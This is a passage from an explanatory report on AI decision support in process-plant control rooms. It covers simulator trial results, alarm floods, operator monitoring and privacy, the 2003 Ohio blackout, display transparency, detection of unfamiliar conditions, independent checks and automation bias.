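The shorter times are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers timed people from the moment the fault began, and the tool often showed the fault before the first alarm. An early warning without a recommendation, or an ordinary alarm with a tighter limit, might have saved much of the same time. No group had only an early warning, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the recommended steps and settings.

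The study also reports better "overall performance" with the AI in both simple upsets. This adds little, because the researchers graded overall performance in those upsets by how quickly people recovered.

In the flood, the only clear difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms. With about 21 people in each group, though, the trial could have missed a useful effect. It had a good chance of detecting a gain only if the success rate rose from about 35 per cent to roughly 75 per cent.

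*Managing the unexpected* also uses two statistical models to estimate each group's chance of success in the flood. One is a Bayesian network, which uses linked probabilities to represent how the measurements and the outcome depend on one another. The other is logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability.

| Estimated chance of success in the flood | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 (AI) |
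|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The Bayesian network ranks the AI group third of the four, and the logistic regression ranks it first. The logistic regression gives the group number a single weight, which builds in a steady trend from group 1 to group 4. The Bayesian network has no such built-in trend, so its estimates are probably closer to what happened. Even so, the gap between 36 and 31 per cent amounts to about one person in a group of 21, so a supplier or critic who quoted either ranking would not have shown much about the AI.

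Ordinary alarm priorities have somewhat better support. In the flood scenario, significantly fewer people failed in group 2, which differed from group 1 only in having a prioritised alarm list. However, this was one of 31 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two of those would look significant by chance. The result is still consistent with the argument for sorting out the alarm list before buying an AI tool.

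### Why the advice may have failed in the flood

The form of the advice is one likely reason. For the overheating reactor, the agent's ideal setting repeatedly rose and fell, so following it required repeated abrupt changes. An automatic controller can make these easily, but they are hard for a person who is also handling a flood of alarms. Abbas and colleagues found that participants' settings differed more from the agent's during the alarm flood, and that the AI group's reported workload rose. The blinking button probably made this harder because it signalled every change in the advice.

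Abbas and colleagues see two options, automating the response fully or leaving it to the operator. The tool could also recommend a range of settings that stays valid for several minutes, so that a person can follow the advice, even if this controls the temperature a little less tightly. A company that wants exact settings should check how often they change and how long an operator takes to enter each one.

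Competition for attention is another likely reason. During the alarm flood, the supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm. Amazu and colleagues observed that none of them did. If people could not follow a supervisor's correct instruction while other alarms were active, an on-screen instruction is unlikely to work better. Single instructions probably work only when the alarm system also suppresses unimportant alarms.

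### Lower workload and perhaps lower awareness

Abbas and colleagues compared people who had only on-screen procedures with people who also had the AI. They report 47 participants in total, although their group sizes of 23 and 25 add up to 48. The AI group reported a lower workload on a standard questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and similar strains.

The AI group also scored lower on situation awareness, which the researchers measured with a self-rating questionnaire and with spoken questions during the upset. The paper's abstract and conclusion state that awareness rose, but the results and discussion sections both report the drop, and they are more reliable because they describe the data.

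The drop is uncertain because the researchers did not question everyone in the same way. Most participants answered the spoken questions at around minutes 6, 8 and 12. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Experiment data* that people with the AI answered right after specific actions, sometimes as early as minute 2, when there was less to know. Some of the questions they were asked were also about the AI's suggestion, while the other participants answered questions about the alarms. The drop is therefore a reason for caution more than a reliable measurement, though it is what one would expect if people accepted the tool's diagnosis and looked less at the readings behind it.

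An operator who skips the diagnosis has less to do but also learns less about the plant, so lower workload and lower awareness can have the same cause. A company should not treat a better workload score as evidence of safety unless it has also measured awareness.

### The advice was never deliberately wrong

The researchers treated the AI's advice as the best possible response and used the distance between a participant's setting and the AI's as a measure of performance. Participants who stayed close to the advice recovered faster, and those who trusted the AI more reacted sooner.

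Under these conditions, someone who accepted every suggestion without reading it would have done very well. In a plant where the tool is sometimes wrong, the same habit would be automation bias, and the trial provides no way to distinguish it from justified trust. One participant ignored the AI, relied on the procedures and failed, then gave the AI a high trust score. Abbas and colleagues suggest that this person expected to have done better with the advice. That expectation is reasonable after an afternoon of correct advice, but an operator could not safely expect the same of a tool with an unknown error rate.

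Equinor's control room assistant was discontinued because its decisions were unreliable, but Ludvigsen does not report how often operators in the simulator noticed the unreliable decisions or what they did about them. A company would need that information before relying on operators to catch mistakes.

The Collaborative Intelligence results also provide little evidence about assistants based on language models. The project's tool selected its messages from a prewritten list, so the researchers could check every one before the trial. A language model writes new sentences during the upset. These may vary in length, and they can be wrong but still read well. Tests on a simulated plant can show whether the model's proposed actions work, but only a trial with operators can show how long they need to read and check the text, and whether they notice when it is wrong.

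### Two sets of instructions on one screen

People in the AI group could see both the AI's short list of steps and the full on-screen procedure. Amazu and colleagues observed that several did not notice the list at first, and many preferred the procedure even after noticing the list. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through the procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, became confused, thought the two conflicted and stopped using the AI.

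The AI's steps were mostly a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the situation. An operator in a hurry can mistake a missing step for a disagreement between the AI and the procedure. Some people also skipped crucial steps while following the AI and so failed to solve the problem. It would be safer to show one procedure, with the steps that apply now highlighted and the others still visible, so that the operator can see what the tool left out.

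Participants were also often unsure whether their actions were working. Some gave up on correct advice and tried something else, which was occasionally wrong. Pressure can take minutes to respond to a change in flow, so correct advice can seem to fail at first. The tool should show what the operator ought to see next and when, such as "pressure should start to fall within two minutes". The operator then has a reason to wait and, if the pressure doesn't fall, an early sign that the advice is wrong. Some of the on-screen procedures had a similar fault, with instructions to wait that didn't specify how long.

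Based on these observations, Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators use their own judgement first and open the AI's suggestions when they want help, rather than seeing them immediately. This would keep operators diagnosing faults themselves, but the researchers never tested it. It also conflicts with their own timing results. The clearest benefit came from a tool that showed the fault early and automatically, whereas an operator who has no alarm and suspects nothing won't open the suggestions.

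A company can largely avoid this conflict by separating detection from recommendation. The tool would show immediately that a reading is abnormal, but show the likely cause and recommended steps only when the operator presses a button. Operators would still get the early warning and could form their own view before seeing the tool's.

### Predicting which operators will fail

To show advice only when the operator needs it, the software has to detect that need. *Managing the unexpected* tests whether the plant's own logs are enough for this, without eye-trackers or other wearable equipment.

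The study used a Bayesian network and a logistic regression to predict from the trial data whether each run would succeed or fail. The inputs included the number of alarms, how many of them the participant acknowledged, how many process screens the participant opened, the response time, the type of upset and the kind of support. The Bayesian network was right in 89.5 per cent of cases and the logistic regression in 86 per cent. In an average test set of 82 runs, the Bayesian network identified 18 of the 23 failures and wrongly predicted failure in three or four of the successful runs.

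In these figures, detailed tracking of behaviour adds only a few percentage points to the accuracy of a simple rule. Almost everyone succeeded in the first upset, most succeeded in the second and most failed in the flood. A rule that predicts failure in the flood and success in the other two would have been right about 82 per cent of the time, by the Bayesian network's estimates.

The models also used totals from the whole run, such as the number of alarms and the number of screens opened. Those totals are complete only when the run is over, which is too late to help. The study therefore shows that failed runs can be recognised from their logs, but not that software could identify a failing run five minutes before the reactor overheats.

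The hidden Markov model comes closer to a live prediction because it estimates the state every second. Abbas and colleagues report 95.8 per cent accuracy for it in the flood. They had the model sort the log data into three states, then compared these with the known outcomes. One state appeared only in runs that failed, and they report that it appeared well before the failure. This finding is promising, but it comes from recorded runs, and nobody has shown in this trial that a warning based on that state would have changed what the participant did.

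Failure was also common in the trial but should be rare in a working control room, so false predictions would accumulate as they do for rare plant faults. If operators failed to handle one serious alarm in a hundred, and the Bayesian network performed as well as it did on the students, it would correctly predict about 8 of the 10 failures in every thousand alarms. It would also predict failure about 58 times when the operator was coping, so only about one in eight of its failure predictions would be right.

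Knowing which predictors mattered is more useful than knowing the overall accuracy. For the Bayesian network, the researchers measured how much each predictor reduced the uncertainty about the outcome. The number of alarms reduced it most (0.26), followed by the type of upset (0.20). Measures of the participant's own behaviour scored much lower, with 0.08 for acknowledgements, 0.05 for opened screens and 0.04 for response time. The time to the first action had no predictive value. The type of upset and the number of alarms were also the strongest predictors in the logistic regression.

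### Is this surveillance?

Software can monitor operators minute by minute, recording which screens they open and how fast they respond, then estimating whether they are about to fail. Operators may reasonably fear that these estimates will appear in an appraisal or an accident investigation. *Managing the unexpected* answers that control systems already keep these logs, and that using them is less intrusive than asking people to wear eye-trackers or caps that measure brain activity.

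That answers a complaint about discomfort, but the stronger objection is about who sees the result and how they use it. Scoring a named person from an existing log changes what the log is used for. Abbas and colleagues propose sending the predictions to supervisors as one option, and they acknowledge that disclosing an operator's state raises ethical questions. The EU's AI Act also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour among its high-risk uses.

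Better predictions could make the problem worse. *Managing the unexpected* describes earlier research at the Halden facility in Norway, in which software used system and speech data to classify operators' workload. It was right 61 per cent of the time with data from whole crews, and about 72 per cent when the researchers trained it for a single operator. If that pattern holds, accuracy improves as the company builds a profile of each person. Operators who know about the profile may also change their behaviour, for instance by acknowledging alarms sooner to look attentive, which would make the data less informative.

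Some companies may already use such data. In *Decision Making for Process Control Management in Control Rooms* (Amazu, Abbas and colleagues, 2023), one of the four respondents, a consultant, said that operators' real-time behaviour played no part in decisions about control rooms. The other three answered differently, but four people are too few to show how common the practice is in the industry.

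Companies can avoid most of the dispute because the best predictors in the trial describe the plant rather than the operator. A tool can count alarms and detect an upset without identifying who is on shift. If alarms arrive faster than anyone could handle, the display can switch to a simpler view for every operator without scoring anyone. A company that still wants personal predictions should agree their use with the operators' representatives, show each prediction only to the operator concerned and delete it after the shift.

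### What carries over to a working crew

The trial reasonably supports showing an abnormal reading early, without waiting for a request. The evidence for naming a cause or the right procedure is weaker but still positive. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and others, in which 32 graduate students used a tool that identified which procedure applied to a fault in a nuclear plant. The students made 25 per cent fewer errors and took 25 per cent less time to decide. Neither experiment tested a ranked list of actions. Giving exact settings may help in a slow, simple upset, but in the flood it required more adjustments than people could make.

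The evidence is weakest for saving the AI's advice for moments when operators are overloaded. The alarm flood was the only upset in which operators were clearly overloaded, and the AI made no clear difference there. When alarms arrive faster than operators can handle them, a company would probably do better to remove messages than to add advice.

The amount of time the students saved will not transfer directly to working operators. The students had known the plant for an hour, so a tool that found the right steps saved them a lot of searching. An operator with ten years at the plant may already know those steps. The students also expected a fault, because they had come to the laboratory to deal with one. A working operator may go months between serious upsets and receive many false warnings in the meantime, which makes it harder to act quickly on a real one.

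It is hard to predict whether experienced operators would use the advice more or less than students do. In the AI group, students who said they knew the industry better tended to prefer the written procedures, but those who said they knew control rooms better rated the AI as more helpful and followed it more. These students were rating their own familiarity, so the patterns could easily change in a professional crew. Crews also share the work, so one person can check the tool's diagnosis while another acts. Two people may notice a mistake that one would miss, or each may assume that the other has checked.

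Problems that come from the limits of attention should carry over better to experienced operators. Even experts can't follow a setting that changes every few seconds, and two sets of instructions that seem to disagree will slow them down too. Trained operators can also make simple slips. One participant meant to close a window on the screen but pressed the emergency shutdown instead, because both buttons were blue. An experienced operator is less likely to do that on a familiar display, but a new AI tool usually adds new buttons.

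## Showing when the AI is wrong, and checking it independently

The students in the chemical plant trial could safely follow the AI because its advice was never deliberately made wrong. An operator in a working plant has to notice bad advice, often without an alarm. An alarm sounds when a condition an engineer chose in advance is met, such as a pressure above 50 bar or a sensor that has stopped transmitting, and a wrong answer from an AI tool may not meet any of these conditions.

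### Errors that set off no alarm

Suppose the gas plant's tool has been trained to distinguish five faults. For any set of readings, it calculates a probability for each fault, and the five probabilities always add up to 100 per cent. Then an ice-like plug of gas hydrate blocks the outlet pipe, a fault that was not in the training data. The tool still divides 100 per cent among its five faults, and it may give "stuck valve, 91 per cent" because a plug and a stuck valve raise the pressure in much the same way. The software reports no error because it is working as designed.

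Markussen and colleagues expect that detecting such errors will be the main challenge for using AI safely in many cases, especially where people have to detect them. Rare incidents, like the kick in Bergh's drilling scenario, are the hardest to cover. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), all from Havtil, warn that a tool may miss them for lack of training data.

The inputs can also degrade while the tool keeps running. If dirt blocks the line to a pressure sensor, the reading may freeze at a normal value, and the tool will continue to report normal pressure. Language models pose a further risk because they can make mistakes in fluent language. Markussen and colleagues add that people who use such models for low-risk office work may stop noticing their shortcomings and then trust them too much in riskier work.

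### Ohio, 14 August 2003

Software could fail silently in control rooms long before AI arrived. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The trouble began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. Its computers were supposed to raise an alarm whenever a line tripped (disconnected automatically) or a voltage went outside its limits. The official investigation established these times:

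| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. The alarm program then stalls. |
| 14:27 | A major line trips and reconnects. No alarm sounds. |
| 14:32 | The neighbouring utility AEP phones about the line. FirstEnergy's operator dismisses the information. |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and passes the stalled program to the backup. |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails too. |
| 15:05 | A second major line touches a tree and trips. |
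| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and believe they have solved the problem. The alarms stay frozen. |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and trips. |
| 15:41 | The line that tripped at 14:27 trips again and stays out. |
| 15:42 | A control room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working. |
| About 16:06 | The failures begin to cascade across the region. |

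For 88 minutes, the computer staff didn't know that the alarms had stopped. The rest of the system was still collecting correct data, so operators could have checked the lines by hand if they had known about the failure. They took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was in order, and rejected what callers told them based on their outdated picture of the grid. While the servers were down, the paper charts kept scrolling, but each pen drew a straight line at the last valid value. Investigators found no sign that any operator noticed the straight lines.

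Bad input disabled another tool that afternoon. MISO, the regional coordinator, used software that combined measurements from the grid into one consistent picture and tested what would happen if another line failed. At about 12:15 it began producing wrong results because it still had a disconnected line listed as working. An analyst corrected this but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on, and went to lunch. Colleagues discovered the omission at about 14:40, but by then the software had the wrong status for another line. It was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

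*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the final report by North America's grid reliability council, NERC, attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided, did and failed to do. It does not count the alarm processor's failure as a cause. FirstEnergy's system, for example, had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system, and after the restart the computer staff did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

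A company with an AI tool can avoid the first mistake by having separate software check that the tool is working. The simplest check is a heartbeat, a signal that the tool sends every few seconds, with an alarm if the signal stops. But a heartbeat might not have helped in Ohio, where the restarted server's own diagnostics found every process running while the alarms were still frozen. A better check sends a known test case through the tool every few minutes and raises an alarm if the tool doesn't return the expected answer. The test cases must stay off the operator's list. Passing them shows that the tool is working, but not that its next diagnosis will be right.

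### Transparency for the upset, explanations for training and review

Markussen and colleagues distinguish transparency, which helps the operator understand the present and the near future, from explainability, which helps the operator understand afterwards how the system reached an output. Explainability also helps people learn when the system works and when it doesn't.

In the gas plant, a transparent display might show "Pressure sensor A: 47 bar, rising. Recommending a feed cut." An explanation might be that low flow through a valve indicated as open contributed most to the diagnosis, and that most such cases in the training data were stuck valves. The display helps an operator who has six minutes to respond, while the explanation is more useful in a training session, where operators can compare many cases and learn which faults the tool confuses, or in a review of why the tool was wrong.

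Reading a 150-word explanation takes about 45 seconds at 200 words a minute, nearly as long as the 49 seconds that operators in the earlier simulator study needed on average for a whole alarm. For urgent decisions, Markussen and colleagues suggest giving operators a few essential parameters, visual or audible cues, and a concise description of the proposed action. A reason can fit in that format if it points to something the operator can check, such as "outlet flow is zero". The operator can then open the full explanation with one press.

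A wrong answer can also come with an accurate explanation. If a faulty sensor shows a normal level, the tool may report that level and correctly cite the sensor as the reason. The explanation identifies which instrument to check but gives the operator no reason to suspect it.

Lootz and colleagues want developers to choose a transparent model early in a project if the AI will support people in safety-critical decisions. Deep neural networks, which pass data through many layers of calculation, often predict better but are harder to follow. A less accurate model can be safer if operators catch more of its errors. Suppose an opaque model is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and operators catch none of its errors, while a simpler model is wrong in 8 per cent and operators catch half. The simpler model then leads to wrong actions in 4 per cent of cases instead of 5. Only a trial with operators can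 show how many errors they actually catch.

"Transparent" can also describe automation that users don't notice. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish "seeing-into" transparency, which shows how the automation works, from "seeing-through" transparency, which hides the automation so that users seem to act directly on the task. Their example of the second is MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Its designers deliberately made it run unnoticed. False readings from a single sensor could trigger it, and 346 people died in two crashes. A company that asks a supplier for "transparent" AI should therefore specify that operators must be able to see what the AI is doing.

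### What the display should show

The table gives one possible set of contents for the gas plant's display, with the mistake that each item helps to expose.

| Item | Example | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Current mode | "Advice only" or "Controlling the feed valve" | The operator thinks the AI is in control when it isn't, or the reverse |
| Intended action | "Will reduce feed to 60 per cent in 2 minutes" | The next move does not suit the plant |
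| Measurements used | "Pressure sensor A, outlet flow" | The AI and the display depend on the same sensor |
| Age of the data | "Outlet flow last changed 9 minutes ago" | The reading has frozen |
| Quality of the data | "Sensor A and sensor B differ by 3 bar" | One of the sensors is wrong |
| Uncertainty | "Stuck valve 60 per cent, sensor fault 35 per cent" | Another cause is almost as likely |
| Tested range | "Not tested with the compressor stopped" | The tool has no record in these conditions |

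Measuring the age of a reading requires two numbers: the time since the last message arrived and the time since the value last changed. A frozen sensor can send the same pressure every second, so the data look fresh if only the first number is checked. Real process readings nearly always vary slightly, so a perfectly steady value is suspicious.

Uncertainty is harder to show accurately. If a tool gives diagnoses 60 per cent confidence, about six in ten of them should be right. The supplier can check this on test cases, but the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. In the hydrate example, the tool gave 91 per cent confidence to a fault that wasn't there. The display therefore needs to show the range of conditions tested beside the confidence figure.

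The mode, the intended action and any warning should always be visible, because an operator who doesn't suspect a problem won't look for them. The list of measurements can sit next to the AI's message, and the rest can appear only when something is wrong. Showing everything all the time would give operators seven more items to read during an alarm flood. Markussen and colleagues want the system to warn operators when a fault may have made its information incorrect, so that they can take this into account and bring the plant back to a safe state.

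### How software detects unfamiliar conditions

The simplest warning compares each reading with the lowest and highest values in the data used to test the tool. If the tests covered pressures from 40 to 52 bar, a pressure of 55 bar triggers the warning. This method misses unusual combinations of readings that are each within the tested range.

Suppose the gas outlet valve is normally about 50 per cent open, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 5 points. The outlet flow averages 100 tonnes an hour with a standard deviation of 10. The two normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes this relationship into account:

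**D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − r²)**

Here *z₁* and *z₂* are the numbers of standard deviations by which each reading differs from its average, and *r* is the correlation between the readings. If normal readings follow a bell curve, 99 per cent of them have a distance *D* below about 3.0, so that value can serve as the threshold.

| Valve opening | Outlet flow | z₁ | z₂ | Distance D | Warning |
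|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 per cent | 116 tonnes an hour | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | No |
| 58 per cent | 84 tonnes an hour | 1.6 | −1.6 | 7.2 | Yes |

All four readings are within their usual ranges. But in the second row the valve is more open than usual while less gas passes through it, which suggests a blockage or a false reading.

The same method can miss an obvious fault when it covers too many sensors at once. With 100 sensors that vary independently, *D²* averages 100 for normal readings, and the 99 per cent threshold is about 136. A single sensor that is five standard deviations off adds about 25, so the total will usually stay below the threshold. With two sensors, the threshold is about 9, so the same error would exceed it. Engineers can calculate separate distances for small groups of related sensors, but each extra group adds false warnings.

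Another method is to train several models on different samples of the data and give a warning when their answers disagree. This can reveal conditions in which the data were not enough to determine the answer. But if none of the samples contained a hydrate plug, all the models may mistake one for a stuck valve, and there would be no warning.

These methods can't detect a hazard that leaves the tool's inputs unchanged, such as a gas leak that only a field operator can smell. They also miss false readings that look normal. The tool may be wrong even in familiar conditions, because it may have performed badly in them during testing. A company should therefore limit the tested range to conditions where the tool performed well enough, rather than include every condition it had data for. The absence of a warning means only that the readings resemble those in the test, so the display shouldn't present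 it as "AI OK".

### What more information did for professional operators

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report the most relevant experiments, three studies with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed what automation was doing at the level of individual plant components, including controllers, interlocks (which block unsafe actions) and automatic protection. The benefit did not appear in the third study, where automation carried out the steps of operating procedures and had its own dedicated displays.

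Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to automation that acts more like an independent agent. The reason is less clear. Following a whole procedure may be harder than following one controller, or the separate displays may have drawn operators' attention away from the plant. By analogy, an AI that adjusts two valves, as at Yokkaichi, is closer to the automation in the first two studies. An assistant that works through a procedure during an upset is closer to the automation in the third, so its supplier can't cite the first two studies as evidence that a transparent display will help.

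Evidence from military decision aids is also mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed experiments based on a model with three levels of information: what the automated agent is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen. People sometimes performed better with more information, but adding a level did not always improve performance. Effects on workload were mostly weak or limited to some aspects of it. One experiment found small gains in situation awareness, while another, in which people supervised a robot following a path, found none. The displays also differed in what they showed at each level, so it isn't possible to tell which information helped. Skraaning and colleagues considered the evidence for the model unconvincing.

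An operator can also read a display correctly without noticing that it is wrong. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 nautical navigators had to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. A company could use a similar task to test whether operators understand its display. But an operator may understand "level steady at 2.0 metres" while the process vessel is filling up. The company should also run cases in which the AI is wrong, and record how many operators notice and how long they take.

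None of these results shows that operators with only minutes to act benefit from reading the AI's reasons. A company that wants to add explanations should test them under time pressure, count the time operators spend on verification, and be prepared to remove them.

### A steady level that is rising

In another invented example, a vessel at the gas plant separates liquid from gas. It has straight sides and a cross-section of 10 square metres. The liquid should stay at 2.0 metres, and if it reaches 3.0 metres it will run into the gas pipe. One level sensor supplies the controller, the operator's display, the high-level alarm and an AI tool.

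The sensor begins to drift, and its reading falls by 0.6 metres an hour relative to the true level. The controller closes the liquid outlet slightly to hold the reading at 2.0 metres, so the real level rises by 0.6 metres an hour. The display shows 2.0 metres, the alarm stays quiet and the AI reports a stable level. An operator who checks the AI against the display finds that they agree, even though both are wrong.

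Separate meters measure the liquid entering and leaving the vessel. They show 120 cubic metres an hour going in and 114 coming out. A mass balance compares what goes in with what comes out, because the difference must remain in the vessel or leave some other way. For a liquid of constant density, volumes are enough:

**change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ cross-section**

After half an hour, this gives (120 − 114) × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.3 metres.

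| Minutes since the drift began | Level on the display and in the AI tool | Level calculated from the flows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 30 | 2.0 m | 2.3 m |
| 60 | 2.0 m | 2.6 m |
| 100 | 2.0 m | 3.0 m, the limit |

If each flow meter is accurate to within 1 per cent, their combined error could account for at most about 0.12 metres after half an hour. The 0.3-metre gap is therefore too large for meter error alone to explain, and 70 minutes remain before the liquid reaches the limit.

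The balance shows that something is wrong but not which instrument is at fault. A flow meter may have failed, or liquid may be leaking out. The operator can send a field operator to read the level from a gauge on the vessel and, because overfilling is dangerous, reduce the feed in the meantime. Ordinary software can do the calculation continuously and plot both levels on one trend, so the operator doesn't have to do arithmetic during an upset.

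The AI tool might detect the drift itself if it also used the two flows. That would improve the tool but not provide an independent check, because a fault in the tool could disable both its level estimate and its comparison of the flows. The balance should therefore run on separate hardware. For the same reason, Markussen and colleagues do not count a manual override as an independent barrier if its software runs on the same hardware as the AI.

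### Why agreement can mislead

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables several things that should back each other up. In the example, the shared sensor was the common cause, but a network, a power supply or a maintenance mistake could also be one. Two level sensors of the same type may agree but both be wrong if a technician has entered the wrong liquid density in both.

Suppose the AI misses one hazardous condition in ten, and the operator also misses one in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss one condition in a hundred. But if half of the AI's misses come from a sensor that also misleads the operator, that sensor alone causes both to miss five in a hundred. A company that multiplies the two figures without checking for shared sensors would underestimate the risk at least fivefold.

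Independent detection means noticing the unsafe state through information that doesn't depend on the AI or its input data. Operators can sometimes check an AI result before using it by comparing it with the output of an advisory tool that works without AI. That tool needs its own data as well as a different method, or it will repeat the error. Markussen and colleagues point out that in other cases the only evidence is process data, and operators have to work out from raw measurements that something is wrong.

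They argue that this takes a deep understanding of the process, which is usually far more valuable than understanding how the algorithm works. The level example supports them. The algorithm worked correctly on a false number, so an expert in neural networks would have found nothing wrong. An operator who knew that the inflow and outflow should match could have found the fault without knowing anything about AI.

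Some knowledge of the tool still matters. An operator who knows that the training data contained no start-ups has good reason to distrust the tool during a start-up, even if every reading looks plausible. But a company could teach the tool's limits and inputs in an afternoon. If training time is short, most of it should cover the process. For each important AI output, the operator should know which measurement would show it to be wrong and where to find that measurement.

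### Small deviations and narrow margins

Even an expert can miss a small deviation. If the level sensor in the example drifted by only 0.2 metres an hour, the flow meters would show 120 cubic metres an hour going in and 118 coming out. That difference is small enough to be meter error, but the vessel would still reach its limit in five hours. Waiting for more data might not help, because a constant meter error also builds up in the calculation. A field operator who read the gauge every two hours would have a better chance of finding the fault.

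Markussen and colleagues warn that small deviations are a particular problem when the plant runs close to an unsafe condition. Suppose a pressure normally varies by 1 bar, and operators become suspicious only when it is 2 bar above normal. They still have a margin of 8 bar if the limit is 10 bar above normal, but no margin if the limit is only 2 bar above normal.

An AI that optimises production can narrow this margin, because the most profitable settings often lie near a limit. A company may then gain a few per cent in output but lose the time in which an operator could have noticed a mistake. The company should decide how much margin operators need before letting the AI optimise production, and enforce that margin with a fixed rule outside the AI.

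### The case for automatic barriers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen of Equinor criticise risk management methods that rely too heavily on people as the last barrier and assume that human oversight is possible. Lootz and colleagues found that user representatives sometimes joined AI projects late or concentrated on normal operation, and that projects seldom involved human factors specialists. The people on such a project may never consider how an operator would notice an AI error.

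The safety standards behind Norwegian practice also limit how much risk reduction a company can credit to its operators. For an ordinary control function, the company must assume that a dangerous undetected fault occurs more than once in ten years. It should also assume that a barrier a person has to activate reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. Together, these assumptions allow it to claim no better than one accident in 100 years. To meet a hypothetical target of at most one accident in 10,000 years, it would need a further factor of 100 from barriers that don't rely on the operator.

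In the level example, a second level sensor of a different type could stop the inflow automatically at 2.8 metres, through a safety instrumented system that shares nothing with the AI. It would work even if the display and the AI both gave the level as 2.0 metres and the operator believed them. Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry look for more ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically. They also note that introducing AI may force a company to activate a safety function automatically instead of manually, which could require new types of sensors and more advanced logic. The cost of an AI tool should include that equipment.

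Automatic barriers can still shut the plant down unnecessarily, and the measurements that trigger them don't capture some unsafe states. For those states, Markussen and colleagues raise the possibility that AI could one day activate a safety function that only people can activate now. A company that tries this should let the AI start a shutdown but never prevent one, so that an AI error can stop production unnecessarily but can't remove existing protection.

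Using one AI agent to monitor many safety barriers is riskier than using separate rules. Lootz and colleagues quote the chief executive of a major company on the Norwegian shelf, who favoured AI surveillance of barriers because one agent could handle thousands of fixed rules automatically. This could reveal combinations of weaknesses that separate rules miss, and Ringstad and colleagues also see a use for AI in monitoring the condition of barriers. But an error in a single rule usually affects one barrier, whereas an error in the agent could hide weaknesses in many at once. The company should keep the regular physical tests of each barrier even if the AI reports that all of them are healthy.

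Where neither a person nor a machine can reliably detect the unsafe state in time, the company can keep people out of the danger area while the AI is operating. Markussen and colleagues say that such restrictions are often the easiest way to reduce the risk of harm to people. They work even if no one notices the error, but they don't protect the equipment or prevent a spill.

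## Keeping operators able to take over

Automatic barriers do not cover every unsafe state, so many plants still rely on an operator to take over when the AI fails. But the more the AI does during normal operation, the less the operator practices the skills needed to take over.

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who consider operators unreliable try to automate them away. The designers leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and may give little thought to helping with them. Operators then have to monitor the automation and, if it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates her point that monitoring and taking over both require skill. Unskilled monitors wouldn't know what to look for, and would be useless if they had to take over.

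### How an operator falls out of the loop

Operators are out of the loop when they have lost track of the process because automation has been running it. At Yokkaichi, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, or about 48 times in a 12-hour shift. Each time, they had a reason to look at the column and saw how it responded. When the AI adjusts the valves, they no longer have that reason to look. Bainbridge doubted that even a highly motivated person could keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

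Checking also seems pointless when the AI is usually right, and few people would keep it up with other work waiting. If a tool makes one mistake in 100 outputs and each check takes 4 minutes, finding each mistake takes nearly seven hours of checking.

Operators' control skills fade without practice. An operator who is out of practice moves a valve too far, corrects too soon and may set the pressure swinging, whereas a practised operator moves it once, by about the right amount, and waits. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) adds that people need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even if they still have the skills.

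The cases that reach the operator are also unusually hard, because the AI has already dealt with the ordinary disturbances. If a takeover were needed once a year and five crews shared the shifts, each crew would handle one about every five years, and some operators would never have seen one.

Bainbridge warned that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Those people eventually retire, and Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, expect that future crews in remote control rooms may have no offshore experience.

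*Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026) cites, as evidence that AI can erode expertise, a study of doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. The result is still worrying because the doctors had continued to use the skill.

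### Complacency and automation bias

In 1993 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues tested how well people monitor automation. They had 24 people do three tasks in a flight simulation: keeping on course, managing fuel and watching an automatic system that corrected engine faults. The system sometimes missed a fault, and the participant then had to step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group were much worse at noticing the faults it missed.

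When monitoring was the only task, participants noticed nearly all the misses. Researchers call this lack of checking complacency, but the participants had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, so laziness is a poor explanation. A control room operator who supervises an AI while answering the phone and handling alarms is in much the same position.

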